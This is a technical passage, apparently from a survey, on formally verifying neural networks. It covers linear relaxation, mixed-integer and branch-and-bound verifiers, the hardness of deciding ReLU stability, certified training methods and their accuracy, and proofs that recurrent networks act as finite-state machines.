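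A verifier can also use back-substitution to compare two scores, bounding the difference zᵢ − zⱼ as one formula so that changes common to both scores cancel. Cruder bounds are often enough to rule out some candidates first. Tjeng and colleagues drop any candidate whose upper bound is below another's lower bound, because the dropped candidate can never be the largest.

### Exact answers by splitting into cases

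Some units are stable, but linear relaxation can't prove it with any slopes. In the ball of radius 0.8 around (1, 1.5), z₁ lies between 0.9 and 4.1 and z₂ between −2.1 and 1.1. The lower bound on z₃ uses unit 2's upper line, which has no adjustable slope, and it comes out at −0.2. The true minimum is 0.3. Considering the two states of unit 2 separately is enough to prove that unit 3 is on:

- If unit 2 is off, z₃ equals z₁, which is at least 0.9.
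- If unit 2 is on, z₃ equals −x₁ + 3x₂, which is at least −1.8 + 2.1 = 0.3.

With k unstable units there are up to 2ᵏ cases, and exact methods try to avoid examining most of them.

Tjeng and colleagues do this with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable unit gets a variable a that is 0 or 1, and its output y must satisfy

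y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so these constraints describe the ReLU exactly. A standard solver then minimizes the pre-activation of interest. It first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an inconclusive −0.2 in the example. It then tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, but only where necessary.

Stable units need no such variable, so Tjeng and colleagues first try to prove as many units as possible stable. They calculate an interval for every unit, and use slower, tighter bounds only for units whose interval contains zero. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, with ε = 0.1, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and at least half of the images required no case splitting. When they calculated the bounds over all possible images instead of over the ball around each one, the average time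 rose to 58 seconds, and the average number of cases examined rose from 2 to 650.

For one digit classifier, "Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming" found a misclassified point within distance ε = 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the other images had none. It also verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units.

Branch and bound combines case splitting with linear relaxation. The verifier first computes bounds over the whole input set. If these are inconclusive, it picks an unstable unit and computes separate bounds for the cases where the unit is on and off. It drops every case that the bounds settle and splits the others again, stopping when no cases remain or one yields a counterexample. A verifier can also split the input box into smaller boxes, which suits networks with few inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network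 Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that splitting on a unit may not tighten the bounds by itself, because ordinary bound propagation can't use the condition that defines a case. In the earlier example, we want to know whether z₃ stays below 2.25 in the ball of radius 0.2 around (1, 0.9). If unit 2 is off, z₃ equals z₁, whose upper bound over the ball is 2.3. But z₁ reaches 2.3 only at (1.2, 1.1), where unit 2 is on, so that point isn't part of this case.

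*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) adds a multiple of the condition to the formula. In the off-case, z₂ is at most 0, so z₁ − βz₂ is at least z₁ for any β ≥ 0. An upper bound on this expression is therefore also an upper bound on z₃. With β = 1, the expression equals 2x₂, which is at most 2.2. In the on-case, adding z₂ to −x₁ + 3x₂ also gives 2x₂ and lowers the bound from 2.5 to 2.2. Both bounds are now below 2.25.

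The method, β-CROWN, searches for good values of β and the slopes together. Earlier verifiers had to solve a linear program, an optimization problem with only linear formulas, for every case. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound runs up to a thousand times faster with β-CROWN than in those verifiers. In the worst case, branch and bound has to fix the state of every unstable unit. Only linear formulas and conditions then remain, so the best multipliers give the exact minimum, and the method is therefore complete.

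The table below compares the methods on the ball of radius 0.8 around (1, 1.5), where the true minimum of z₃ is 0.3. The last column gives the approximate work for a network with m layers of n units.

| Method | Lower bound on z₃ | Complete | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | −1.3 | No | 2mn² multiplications, twice an ordinary run of the network |
| Linear relaxation | −0.2 | No | In proportion to m²n³, since every unit needs its own back-substitution |
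| Mixed-integer program or branch and bound | 0.3 | Yes | Up to 2ᵏ cases for k unstable units |

IBP is still widely used despite its loose bounds, mainly in training, which requires recalculating the bounds at every step. The certified training method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) is a recent example.

### Why stability is hard to decide

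A fast method that could always decide whether a unit is stable would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to v variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three different variables, any of which may be negated, as in "A or B or not C".

A single unit can encode the whole question. Give each variable an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A literal, meaning a variable or its negation, then has the value xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ. One hidden layer computes two kinds of penalty:

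- Each clause with literals p, q and s contributes ReLU(1 − p − q − s). This is 1 if all three literals are false and 0 if any is true.
- Each variable contributes ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1). This is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1.

The final unit's pre-activation is z = ½ − P, where P is the sum of all the penalties. If an assignment satisfies the formula, it makes P equal 0 and the unit is on. When every xᵢ is ½, the unit is off because the variables' penalties alone exceed ½. The unit is therefore unstable if the formula is satisfiable.

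Now suppose that no assignment satisfies the formula. Rounding each coordinate of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 then gives an assignment that violates some clause. If the rounding moves that clause's three variables by d₁, d₂ and d₃, the clause's penalty at the original input is at least 1 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃, and the three variables contribute another d₁ + d₂ + d₃ to P. P is therefore at least 1 at every input, so z is at most −½ and the unit is always off. Deciding whether the unit is stable is the same as deciding whether the formula has a solution.

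Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) prove in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* that deciding whether a ReLU unit is stable is NP-hard. Attaching a ReLU to a network's output makes the output's sign determine the unit's state, so deciding stability is at least as hard as checking that sign. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that checking outputs is hard even for networks with one layer.

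Instability, by contrast, is easy to confirm given two activation patterns, one that leaves the unit on and one that leaves it off, because a linear program can quickly check whether allowed inputs produce them. A proof of this kind also requires a limit on how many digits the inputs need. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies such a limit, which an earlier proof lacked.

Deciding stability is NP-hard, so no method can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Approximation is hard too. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate to within a factor of about ln n the size of the smallest l1 change that alters a label, where n is the number of units.

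All of these results concern the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

### Removing stable units

Each additional unit proved stable halves the maximum number of cases an exact method might have to examine. Zhong and colleagues also remove stable units from the network, which makes every later calculation smaller. They delete units that are always off, since these contribute nothing. Units that are always on are linear, so they replace them with direct connections, whose weights they get by multiplying the units' incoming weights by their outgoing weights.

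This connection would skip a layer, which many verifiers don't accept. Zhong and colleagues therefore route it through a few new units, one for each unit in the next layer. In their example, a new unit computes x₁ − x₂ + 1, which can be as low as −1 when the inputs are between −1 and 1. They add 1 to its bias so that it stays on, and subtract 1 in the next layer. If k of a layer's m units are always on and the next layer has n units, m − k + n units remain. They start from the last hidden layer and work backward, so n is already small at each step.

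The reduced network gives exactly the same outputs as the original on every input in the perturbation set, but may differ outside it. Zhong and colleagues used CROWN to find the stable units and reduced the number of ReLU units by a factor of 10.6 on average and 95 at best. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with branch and bound, then ran 1.5 times as fast on average. Another verifier, VeriNet, proved 25.9% more properties.

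A unit that is off for every input in one branch may be on in another, so a bound computed inside a branch proves stability only for that part of the perturbation set. Such bounds are therefore not used to find units that are stable over the whole set.

Adding unstable units makes a network harder to verify. A unit that is always on outputs its input z, which equals ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t for any t, so replacing it with two units that both switch at z = t leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In the 2026 verification competition, the ReluSplitter benchmark included networks altered to have more unstable units but the same outputs. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers allowed three times as long for these problems.

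### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN won the competition in both years. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe its main addition that year, which cuts away parts of a case that the verifier has already settled and tightens the bounds on hidden units in the rest. On one set of control problems, this reduced the size of the problem and the running time by more than half. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, borrows a technique from 3-SAT solvers. It records combinations of unit states that can't occur together, and skips every later case that contains one of them.

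In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines intervals, linear relaxation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound.

The results of SuperSimple, an intentionally simple entry, indicate how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple runs an attack and then linear relaxation with adjustable slopes, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because the designers of several benchmarks left out problems that CROWN could solve alone, and because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

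Exact verification has become much faster on small networks. One benchmark uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units. Verifying each problem originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. A verification competition now allows 116 seconds per problem.

But exact verification can time out even on networks trained to be certifiable. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. The timeout rate was 14% for one classifier and below 2% for the two trained and tested with the largest ε.

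Memory is a separate constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights of wide networks between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% and left every bound bit-for-bit identical. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes used more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights no longer addressed the main bottleneck.

### Intervals over weights

IBP can also cover uncertain weights. If a weight and the activation it multiplies each lie in an interval, their product is largest and smallest when both are at endpoints of their intervals, so four multiplications are enough to bound it. Adding up the bounds on these products bounds the pre-activation, and the induction proof still holds. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run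 of the network.

In the example, fix the input at (2, 1) and let every first-layer weight change by up to t. Then z₁ and z₂ each have radius 2t + t = 3t, and the lower bound on z₃ is 1 − 9t. This certifies unit 3 for t below 1/9. IBP is exact here, because units 1 and 2 have separate weights and their worst cases can occur together. If the second layer's weights can also change by up to t, the lower bound becomes

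(1 − t)(3 − 3t) − (2 + t)(1 + 3t) = 1 − 13t

and the limit falls to 1/13, again exactly. In deeper networks, several units can depend on the same uncertain weight, and IBP becomes loose again. In return, it avoids the systems of polynomial inequalities that, as Wurm showed, make exact verification over weights so hard.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use these bounds to let a model keep learning without losing what it has already learned. They search for a large box around the current weights in which the model provably keeps a required accuracy on held-out examples from its earlier task. The search alternates between gradient steps that enlarge the box and steps that increase the penalty when the bounds violate the requirement. They then certify the finished box. Later training may use any data and algorithm, as long as it moves every weight that leaves the box back to the nearest edge.

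The method certifies accuracy, but IBP also bounds every hidden unit, so the same calculation can show which units keep their state for a given example. Uncertainty in the early layers widens the intervals in all later ones, so the method tends to let early weights change very little, and in deep networks it can effectively freeze them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained all of an 18-layer image classifier on the first task, but only its last layer on later tasks.

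## Can networks be trained to have larger margins?

Training can make certificates easier to get by widening the margins or by reducing how far a perturbation moves each pre-activation. Lee and colleagues' regularizer enlarges the pattern radius this way, but the balls in which the pattern stays fixed are still very small. For larger balls, researchers train with interval bounds. Some penalize every hidden unit whose interval contains zero, while others use certified training, which penalizes only the final scores. A similar penalty can widen the gap between the scores of a language model's top two tokens, so that rounding errors don't change which token it picks.

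### Penalizing intervals that contain zero

Xiao and colleagues introduced the penalty on hidden units in 2018, and it is now mainly of historical interest. For each unit with bounds l and u, they add this term to the training loss:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is negative when the interval crosses zero and positive when it lies on one side. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the term is near 1 for a very unstable unit and near −1 for a unit that is stable by a wide margin. An interval from −2.1 to 1.1 gives a value of 0.86, one from −0.3 to 0.5 gives −0.69, and one from 0.5 to 1.5 gives −0.94. Multiplying the signs of the two bounds would identify unstable units exactly, but the sign function is flat, so it provides no gradient for training.

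The penalty depends on the scale of the pre-activations as well as on stability. The rescaling that Lee and colleagues rely on can also shrink a unit's pre-activation by a factor of 10, which makes u·l 100 times smaller. The penalty on an unstable unit can therefore fall without the unit becoming stable.

On MNIST with ε = 0.1, training with a strong penalty left 16% as many unstable units as training without it. Verification ran 65 times as fast, and accuracy dropped by one percentage point. Milder penalties made verification 4 to 13 times as fast and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Bringing more weights to zero had already produced a larger gain, because it leaves the solver with fewer variables. Without those extra zeros, the verifier could prove only 19% of images robust, even with an hour for each. A training penalty on the absolute values of the weights raised the share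 to 82%, and removing the smallest remaining weights raised it to 89%, both with a limit of two minutes per image.

The results were less favorable on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. With ε = 8/255, the penalty raised the share of images that the verifier could prove robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy on unmodified images fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The share of images that withstood a gradient attack also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the new network was probably less robust even though it was easier to verify.

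*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that this approach does not verify the original network, and describes a verifier that finds and uses stable units without changing the network. The objection matters most to someone who wants to explain an existing model, since a certificate for a retrained copy does not apply to the original.

### Training on worst-case bounds

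IBP certified training passes a box around each training image through the network, which gives an interval for every class score. It then computes the loss using the lowest score in the correct class's interval and the highest score in every other class's interval.

For two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(wrong score − right score)). If the right score is 3 ± 0.5 and the wrong one is 1 ± 0.8, the ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.13. In the worst case, the scores are 2.5 and 1.8, and the loss is about 0.40. Training can lower the worst-case loss by moving the scores apart or by narrowing their intervals.

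The intervals of an untrained network can be so wide that training on them at full ε is unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the original remedy, which raises ε gradually from zero over hundreds of passes through the data. The loss during this period is

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss)

where κ falls from 1 to 0. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, followed one such schedule for CIFAR-10. It had 2,000 passes, of which the first 100 used ordinary training and the next 800 raised ε. A later version, which chooses the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, needed 160 passes in total.

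Recent methods also use adversarial training, which attacks each training image and trains the network on the result. The loss on an attacked image is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the IBP loss is an upper bound. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two, while SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around an attacked image. Neither method's loss is a sound bound on the worst case, but the certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

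### Why loose bounds can train better

Melis and colleagues note that training with linear relaxations has consistently given worse results than training with IBP, even though linear relaxations give tighter and so more accurate bounds. They cite earlier work that attributes this to jumps in the tighter bounds, which make the loss harder to minimize.

The three-unit network shows how a jump can arise. In the ball of radius 0.2 around (1, 0.9), unit 2's interval runs from −0.3 to 0.5, and the common slope rule gives an upper bound of 2.5 on z₃. Lowering unit 2's bias steadily raises this bound, until it reaches 2.7 at a bias of −0.1. At that point the interval's upper end no longer exceeds its lower end in absolute value, so the rule changes the slope from 1 to 0 and the bound drops to 2.3. Gradient descent would not find this drop, because just before it, a step to reduce the bound would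 raise the bias. The IBP bound is 2.3 throughout.

Training with IBP also makes the IBP bounds tighter. IBP ignores cancellation between paths through the network, so its bounds are exact when all the paths from each input coordinate change the output in the same direction. Training can therefore tighten them by avoiding cancellation, but this limits the functions the network can compute.

The advantage of loose bounds depends on the perturbation set. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that the tightest relaxation they tested worked best for training with l2 balls, and also with l-infinity balls of radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Results from Kaulen and colleagues fit this pattern. They compared plain IBP with CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the hidden layers and the tighter CROWN bounds for the output. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.78% standard accuracy (on unmodified images) and 59.86% certified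 accuracy (the share of images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust), against 71.40% and 55.54% for plain IBP. At 8/255, plain IBP had the higher certified accuracy, 35.35% against 34.41%.

### Learning from robust teachers

Adversarially trained networks usually classify more images correctly and withstand more attacks than certified ones, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a certified student with the same architecture.

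In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains a student network to reproduce the features of an empirically robust teacher, meaning the activations just before the last layer. The method, CC-Dist, penalizes the squared distance between the teacher's features on the original image and the student's features under perturbation, which it computes from a mixture of an attacked image and IBP bounds. Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, CC-Dist raised average standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the margin of error. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255, the student reached 28.62% standard and 14.12% certified accuracy.

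AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The IBP loss is a separate term. Adversarial training with ordinary labels always rewards a larger lead for the correct class, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the student's scores for them should differ by log 18, or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that such targets make the loss smoother.

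The weight α on the IBP loss controls the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues varied it from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Standard accuracy rose as α fell, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

With the same teacher and training setup on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-Dist certified 59.80%. But De Palma's own CC-Dist networks reached 64.43%, so the choice of teacher and settings probably accounts for much of this difference.

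### Retuning the older methods

Kaulen and colleagues suspected that poor tuning had distorted earlier comparisons, so they ran an automated search of 300 trials per benchmark for the settings that gave the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. They list two retuned networks for each method. The table includes the one with the higher certified accuracy, next to the 2026 distillation results. Each cell shows standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

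| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
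| Adversarial training (De Palma's teachers) | 88.23 / 1.2 | 78.16 / 0.0 | 47.18 / 17.4 |

The teachers' certified accuracy is for the first 500 test images only, because verifying them takes so long.

On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has a higher certified accuracy than either distillation method, but CC-Dist still has the best standard accuracy. Nobody has tuned the distillation methods with the same search, so they may improve too. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is only half a point above plain IBP, a method from 2018. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

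The limit may come from ReLU networks themselves, as De Palma suspects. SortNet, whose architecture ensures that its outputs never change faster than its inputs, reaches 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255.

All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, as is common in the field. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using images held out from the training set, the results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

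### The cost in accuracy

Making a network certifiable mainly reduces its standard accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues' student was 19.86 points less accurate than its teacher on unmodified images, but only 5.30 points less accurate under AutoAttack. At 2/255, the gaps were 9.46 and 4.02 points. On MNIST, the student stayed within a point of its teacher on both measures.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute certified training's lower accuracy to over-regularization, meaning that training constrains the network more than the task requires. Bounds are looser for unstable units, so they include scores that no allowed input produces. If these scores favor the wrong class, training tries to correct an error that the network doesn't make. The problem should be worse when ε is larger or when images of different classes are closer together. In experiments on artificial data,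 both changes increased the number of unstable units during training and widened the accuracy gap between certified and adversarial training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues concede that they cannot vary the number of unstable units while holding everything else fixed, so they have shown only that it correlates with the accuracy gap.

Stability also directly limits the functions a network can represent. If every unit is stable throughout a ball, the network is linear there, and k unstable units allow at most 2ᵏ linear pieces. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable units than remained after training with their penalty.

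### Do such networks still vary across inputs?

Tjeng and colleagues reply that a network can be nearly linear around each image and still compute different linear functions around different images. Their results allow a partial test of this. They examined four MNIST networks, each with 4,804 units and trained with a linear relaxation for a different ε. The table shows the average number of units per image that they could prove always on or always off within that ε.

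| ε | Always on | Always off | Not proved stable | Test error | Upper limit on pattern difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,553 | 3,130 | 121 | 1.89% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 3,203 | 1,486 | 116 | 4.23% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 3,991 | 662 | 151 | 11.40% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4,353 | 279 | 173 | 26.13% | 17% |

The last column follows from the counts. If a unit is on for a share p of the images, its states on two randomly chosen images differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For a given average p, this probability averaged over all units is largest when every unit has the same p. At ε = 0.4, at least 90.6% of units are on for a typical image, so two images differ in at most 17% of units on average.

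The reply holds for the first network. A single linear formula misclassifies roughly 8% of MNIST digits, so a network with 1.89% error must use different formulas for different images. The reply becomes less convincing as ε grows, since the patterns can differ less and the error rises well above 8%. But larger perturbations also make the task harder, so the loss of variety may not cause the errors. The counts are also averages, so they don't show whether the same units are on for every image.

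The first network's margins were only about as large as its training required. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of units they could not prove stable rose sharply once the perturbation size passed 0.102, just above the 0.1 used in training.

A network can have a large share of always-on units and still be accurate. A fifth network, with the same architecture but trained on attacked images at ε = 0.1, had an average of 3,383 provably always-on units, more than twice as many as the first network, and a test error of only 0.96%. It also had 546 units that Tjeng and colleagues could not prove stable, compared with 121 in the first network. Verification took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5, and some images timed out. The verifier could therefore show only that between 4.21% and 7.21% of test images were misclassified or could be changed into errors, while for the first network it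 reached a result for every image.

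## Can a recurrent network be proved to act as a finite-state machine?

A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and applies the same units at every step, so a certificate for sequences of any length has to cover an unlimited number of layers. Interval bounds usually widen with each layer and would become useless after enough steps, but some recurrent networks have bounds that provably never widen. These networks act as finite-state machines, and the internal decision that stays stable is which state the machine is in.

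### How a state gets lost

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the whole string. The automaton below starts in state A, and its only accepting state is C. It accepts the strings of 0s and 1s that contain two 1s in a row.

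| State | Meaning | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No 11 yet, and the last symbol was not a 1 | A | B |
| B | No 11 yet, and the last symbol was a 1 | A | C |
| C | 11 has occurred | C | C |

*Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) and *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* (Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues, 2000) give rules for choosing a network's weights so that it follows a given automaton. Both use one unit per state, and the unit for the current state should be near 1 and the others near 0.

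In the simplest version, from Carrasco and colleagues, each unit adds up the values of its predecessors, which are the units for all the states that lead to its own state on the current symbol. Its new value is

g(H · (sum of predecessors − ½)), where g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function g is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and H is the weight strength. On the symbol 0, for example, unit A's predecessors are A and B, unit C's only predecessor is C, and unit B has none.

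If H were infinite, g would be a step function and every unit would be exactly 0 or 1. With a finite H, each unit is slightly off, and the errors feed into the next step. For example, when the input is 11 followed by a run of 0s, the automaton stays in state C, so unit A should stay near 0. With H = 5, unit A is 0.17 after the first 0, 0.31 after the fourth and 0.59 after the eighth. Unit C is still at 0.86 by then, so the network appears to be in both state C, which means that 11 has occurred, and state A, which means that it hasn't.

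### The band induction

A large enough H prevents this drift. Carrasco and colleagues divide each unit's range into a low band, a high band and a forbidden band between them. In the example, H = 8, the low band runs from 0 to 0.05, and the high band runs from 0.95 to 1.

Suppose that the unit for the current state is in the high band and all the others are in the low band. This is true at the start, when unit A is 1 and the others are 0. Now any symbol arrives:

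- The unit for the next state has the current state's unit among its predecessors, which contributes at least 0.95. The others contribute at least 0. The new value is therefore at least g(8 × 0.45) = g(3.6) = 0.973, which is in the high band.
- No other unit has the current state's unit as a predecessor, because the current state leads to only one state on this symbol. All of its predecessors are therefore low. In this automaton a unit has at most two, which contribute at most 0.10 together. The new value is at most g(8 × (−0.40)) = g(−3.2) = 0.039, which is in the low band.

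Every unit is again in the right band, so the same argument applies to every later symbol. Two inequalities are therefore enough to certify the network on strings of any length.

The logistic function is nearly flat at both ends, which keeps the bounds from widening. An error of up to 0.05 in each predecessor produces an error of at most 0.039. Noise that added an error of 0.01 to every unit at every step would still leave all the values in their bands. Carrasco and colleagues treat only noiseless networks but point out that their results extend to bounded noise. They also cite a proof that networks with Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, can't recognize every language that finite automata can.

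For a general automaton, let m be the fan-in, the largest number of predecessors that any unit has on any one symbol. If the low band ends at p and the high band starts at q, the induction needs

g(H(q − ½)) ≥ q and g(H(mp − ½)) ≤ p

The smallest H that allows suitable bands for m = 2 is 7.178, with p = 0.0753 and q = 0.9659. At these values, each worst case falls exactly on the edge of its band.

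Omlin and Giles use slightly different weights. They add a weight of −H that switches a state's unit off when the automaton leaves that state, and a separate output unit that signals acceptance. Their proof instead follows the fixed points of the update, the values that a step leaves unchanged. It explains why H must be above 4 even for a unit with a single predecessor. At a smaller H, repeated updates bring every starting value to 0.5, and the network loses the information about whether the unit was high or low.

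### How strong the weights must be

The required H depends on the fan-in and not directly on the number of states or symbols. According to Carrasco and colleagues, H must be just above 4 for a fan-in of 1, 8.36 for 3, 9.14 for 4 and 11.47 for 10. H grows more slowly than in proportion to the logarithm of the fan-in. But the fan-in can be as large as the number of states, so in the worst case larger automata need stronger weights.

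In a different construction, where every zero weight becomes −H and the network has no biases, the required H depends on the number of states instead. For a three-state automaton such as the example, the required H falls from 7.18 to 3.11. Smaller weights are useful when the network will be trained further, because a logistic unit near 0 or 1 has almost no slope and gradient descent can hardly change it.

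Omlin and Giles tested their construction on random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states, using 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols for each. The networks classified every string correctly once the strength H exceeded 6.0, 6.2 and 6.1 respectively, so the required strength was almost the same for all three sizes. For the automaton with 100 states, the worst-case theory gives a required strength of 13.8.

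The gap comes from the fan-in. In a random automaton, a state has on average about one predecessor per symbol, regardless of the number of states. Omlin and Giles then took ten random automata with 100 states each and redirected more and more of the transitions on one symbol to a single state. As they did so, the H needed to classify 100 test strings generally rose, in some cases until three quarters of all states led to that state.

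Carrasco and colleagues found a similar gap in machines with 81 to 165 states, which they tested on 200 strings of 2,000 symbols. Between 54% and 78% of the theoretical H was enough to keep units on the correct side of 0.5, while keeping them within the theoretical bands took 88% to 95%. Some small machines needed the full theoretical H to stay within the bands, because a state that leads back to itself can settle exactly on the edge of the high band.

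The theory's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the three-state example, H = 6 is below the theoretical minimum, but unit A still levels off at about 0.12 during a long run of 0s. A network with H below this minimum may therefore be stable on every string, but neither the induction nor a test on 1,000 strings proves that it is.

### From built networks to trained ones

All of these networks are built by hand, and Omlin and Giles say explicitly that they do not claim training can find such stable weights. Trained recurrent networks often imitate an automaton well on strings about as long as those in the training data. Carrasco and colleagues describe how, on longer strings, the clusters of hidden vectors that represent the states blur and eventually merge.

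One response is to extract an automaton from the trained network. A simple method runs the network on many strings, groups the hidden vectors into clusters, treats each cluster as a state, and records which cluster follows which on each symbol. The extracted automaton is often correct, and it then works on strings of any length, including those on which the network fails. This difference leads to the main objection to the method, as critics cited by Carrasco and colleagues argue that the extracted automaton may not reflect the network's computation.

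The band induction shows that one can prove a network acts as a finite-state machine by finding a region of hidden vectors for each state. The regions must not overlap, and every symbol must send each region entirely into the region of the correct next state. They need not be boxes. Carrasco and colleagues cite a theorem that any network that still follows an automaton under bounded noise must have regions of this kind. A verifier could in principle check proposed regions by bounding the update for each of the finitely many pairs of region and symbol, but someone must first find regions that pass.

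### Differentiable Exact Learning

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) proves that machines extracted from trained networks are correct, and states what else must hold for the networks themselves to be correct. Each network controls a head that moves over a grid of symbols. At each step the network receives the symbol under the head, writes a symbol and moves the head. The grid can grow without limit, so the network needs to remember only a finite state. The training data contain the actions of a hand-written program, the expert, but not the expert's internal states.

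The networks are unusually simple. Each one multiplies its hidden vector h by a matrix that depends on the current symbol, and uses two more matrices to turn h into scores for each possible symbol to write and each possible move. It takes the highest-scoring symbol and move, so every action consists of two argmax decisions.

After training on 25 examples of binary addition with numbers of at most three digits, several of these networks passed every test with numbers of up to 5,000 digits. The longest of these calculations takes 50,070,010 steps, and every step must match the expert's.

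Even this does not prove that a network adds correctly. Papazov and colleagues construct a 14-state controller that matches the 11-state expert on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also prove that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of controllers, a test length such that agreement up to that length guarantees agreement beyond it. Such an algorithm could decide whether any given program ever stops (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do.

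They therefore extract a finite-state machine in one of two ways and analyze its structure. The first method clusters hidden vectors that lie within a chosen distance of each other, and halves that distance whenever a cluster would have to take two different actions on the same symbol. The second method is for networks in which every matrix column is a probability distribution. Further training concentrates each column on a single entry, and the extracted machine follows the largest entry in each column.

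Eight proofs then show that extracted machines match their experts on every valid input. Five of the machines come from clustering and three from concentrated columns. The proofs cover binary and decimal arithmetic and a universal machine, which simulates any Turing machine described on its grid. As in the band induction, a finite number of local checks proves the result for any number of steps. Each proof divides the expert's work into phases, such as "propagate a carry", and lists the machine states that may occur in each phase. It then checks that, for every allowed symbol, the machine and the expert take the same action and move to matching phases. One machine for binary addition needs 50 checks, and the machine for decimal multiplication needs 1,509. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, wrote the proofs. Papazov and colleagues verified them, and a program checks the local conditions.

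### What carries over to the running network

These proofs are about the extracted machines. They apply to the trained networks only under a further assumption, which differs between the two methods.

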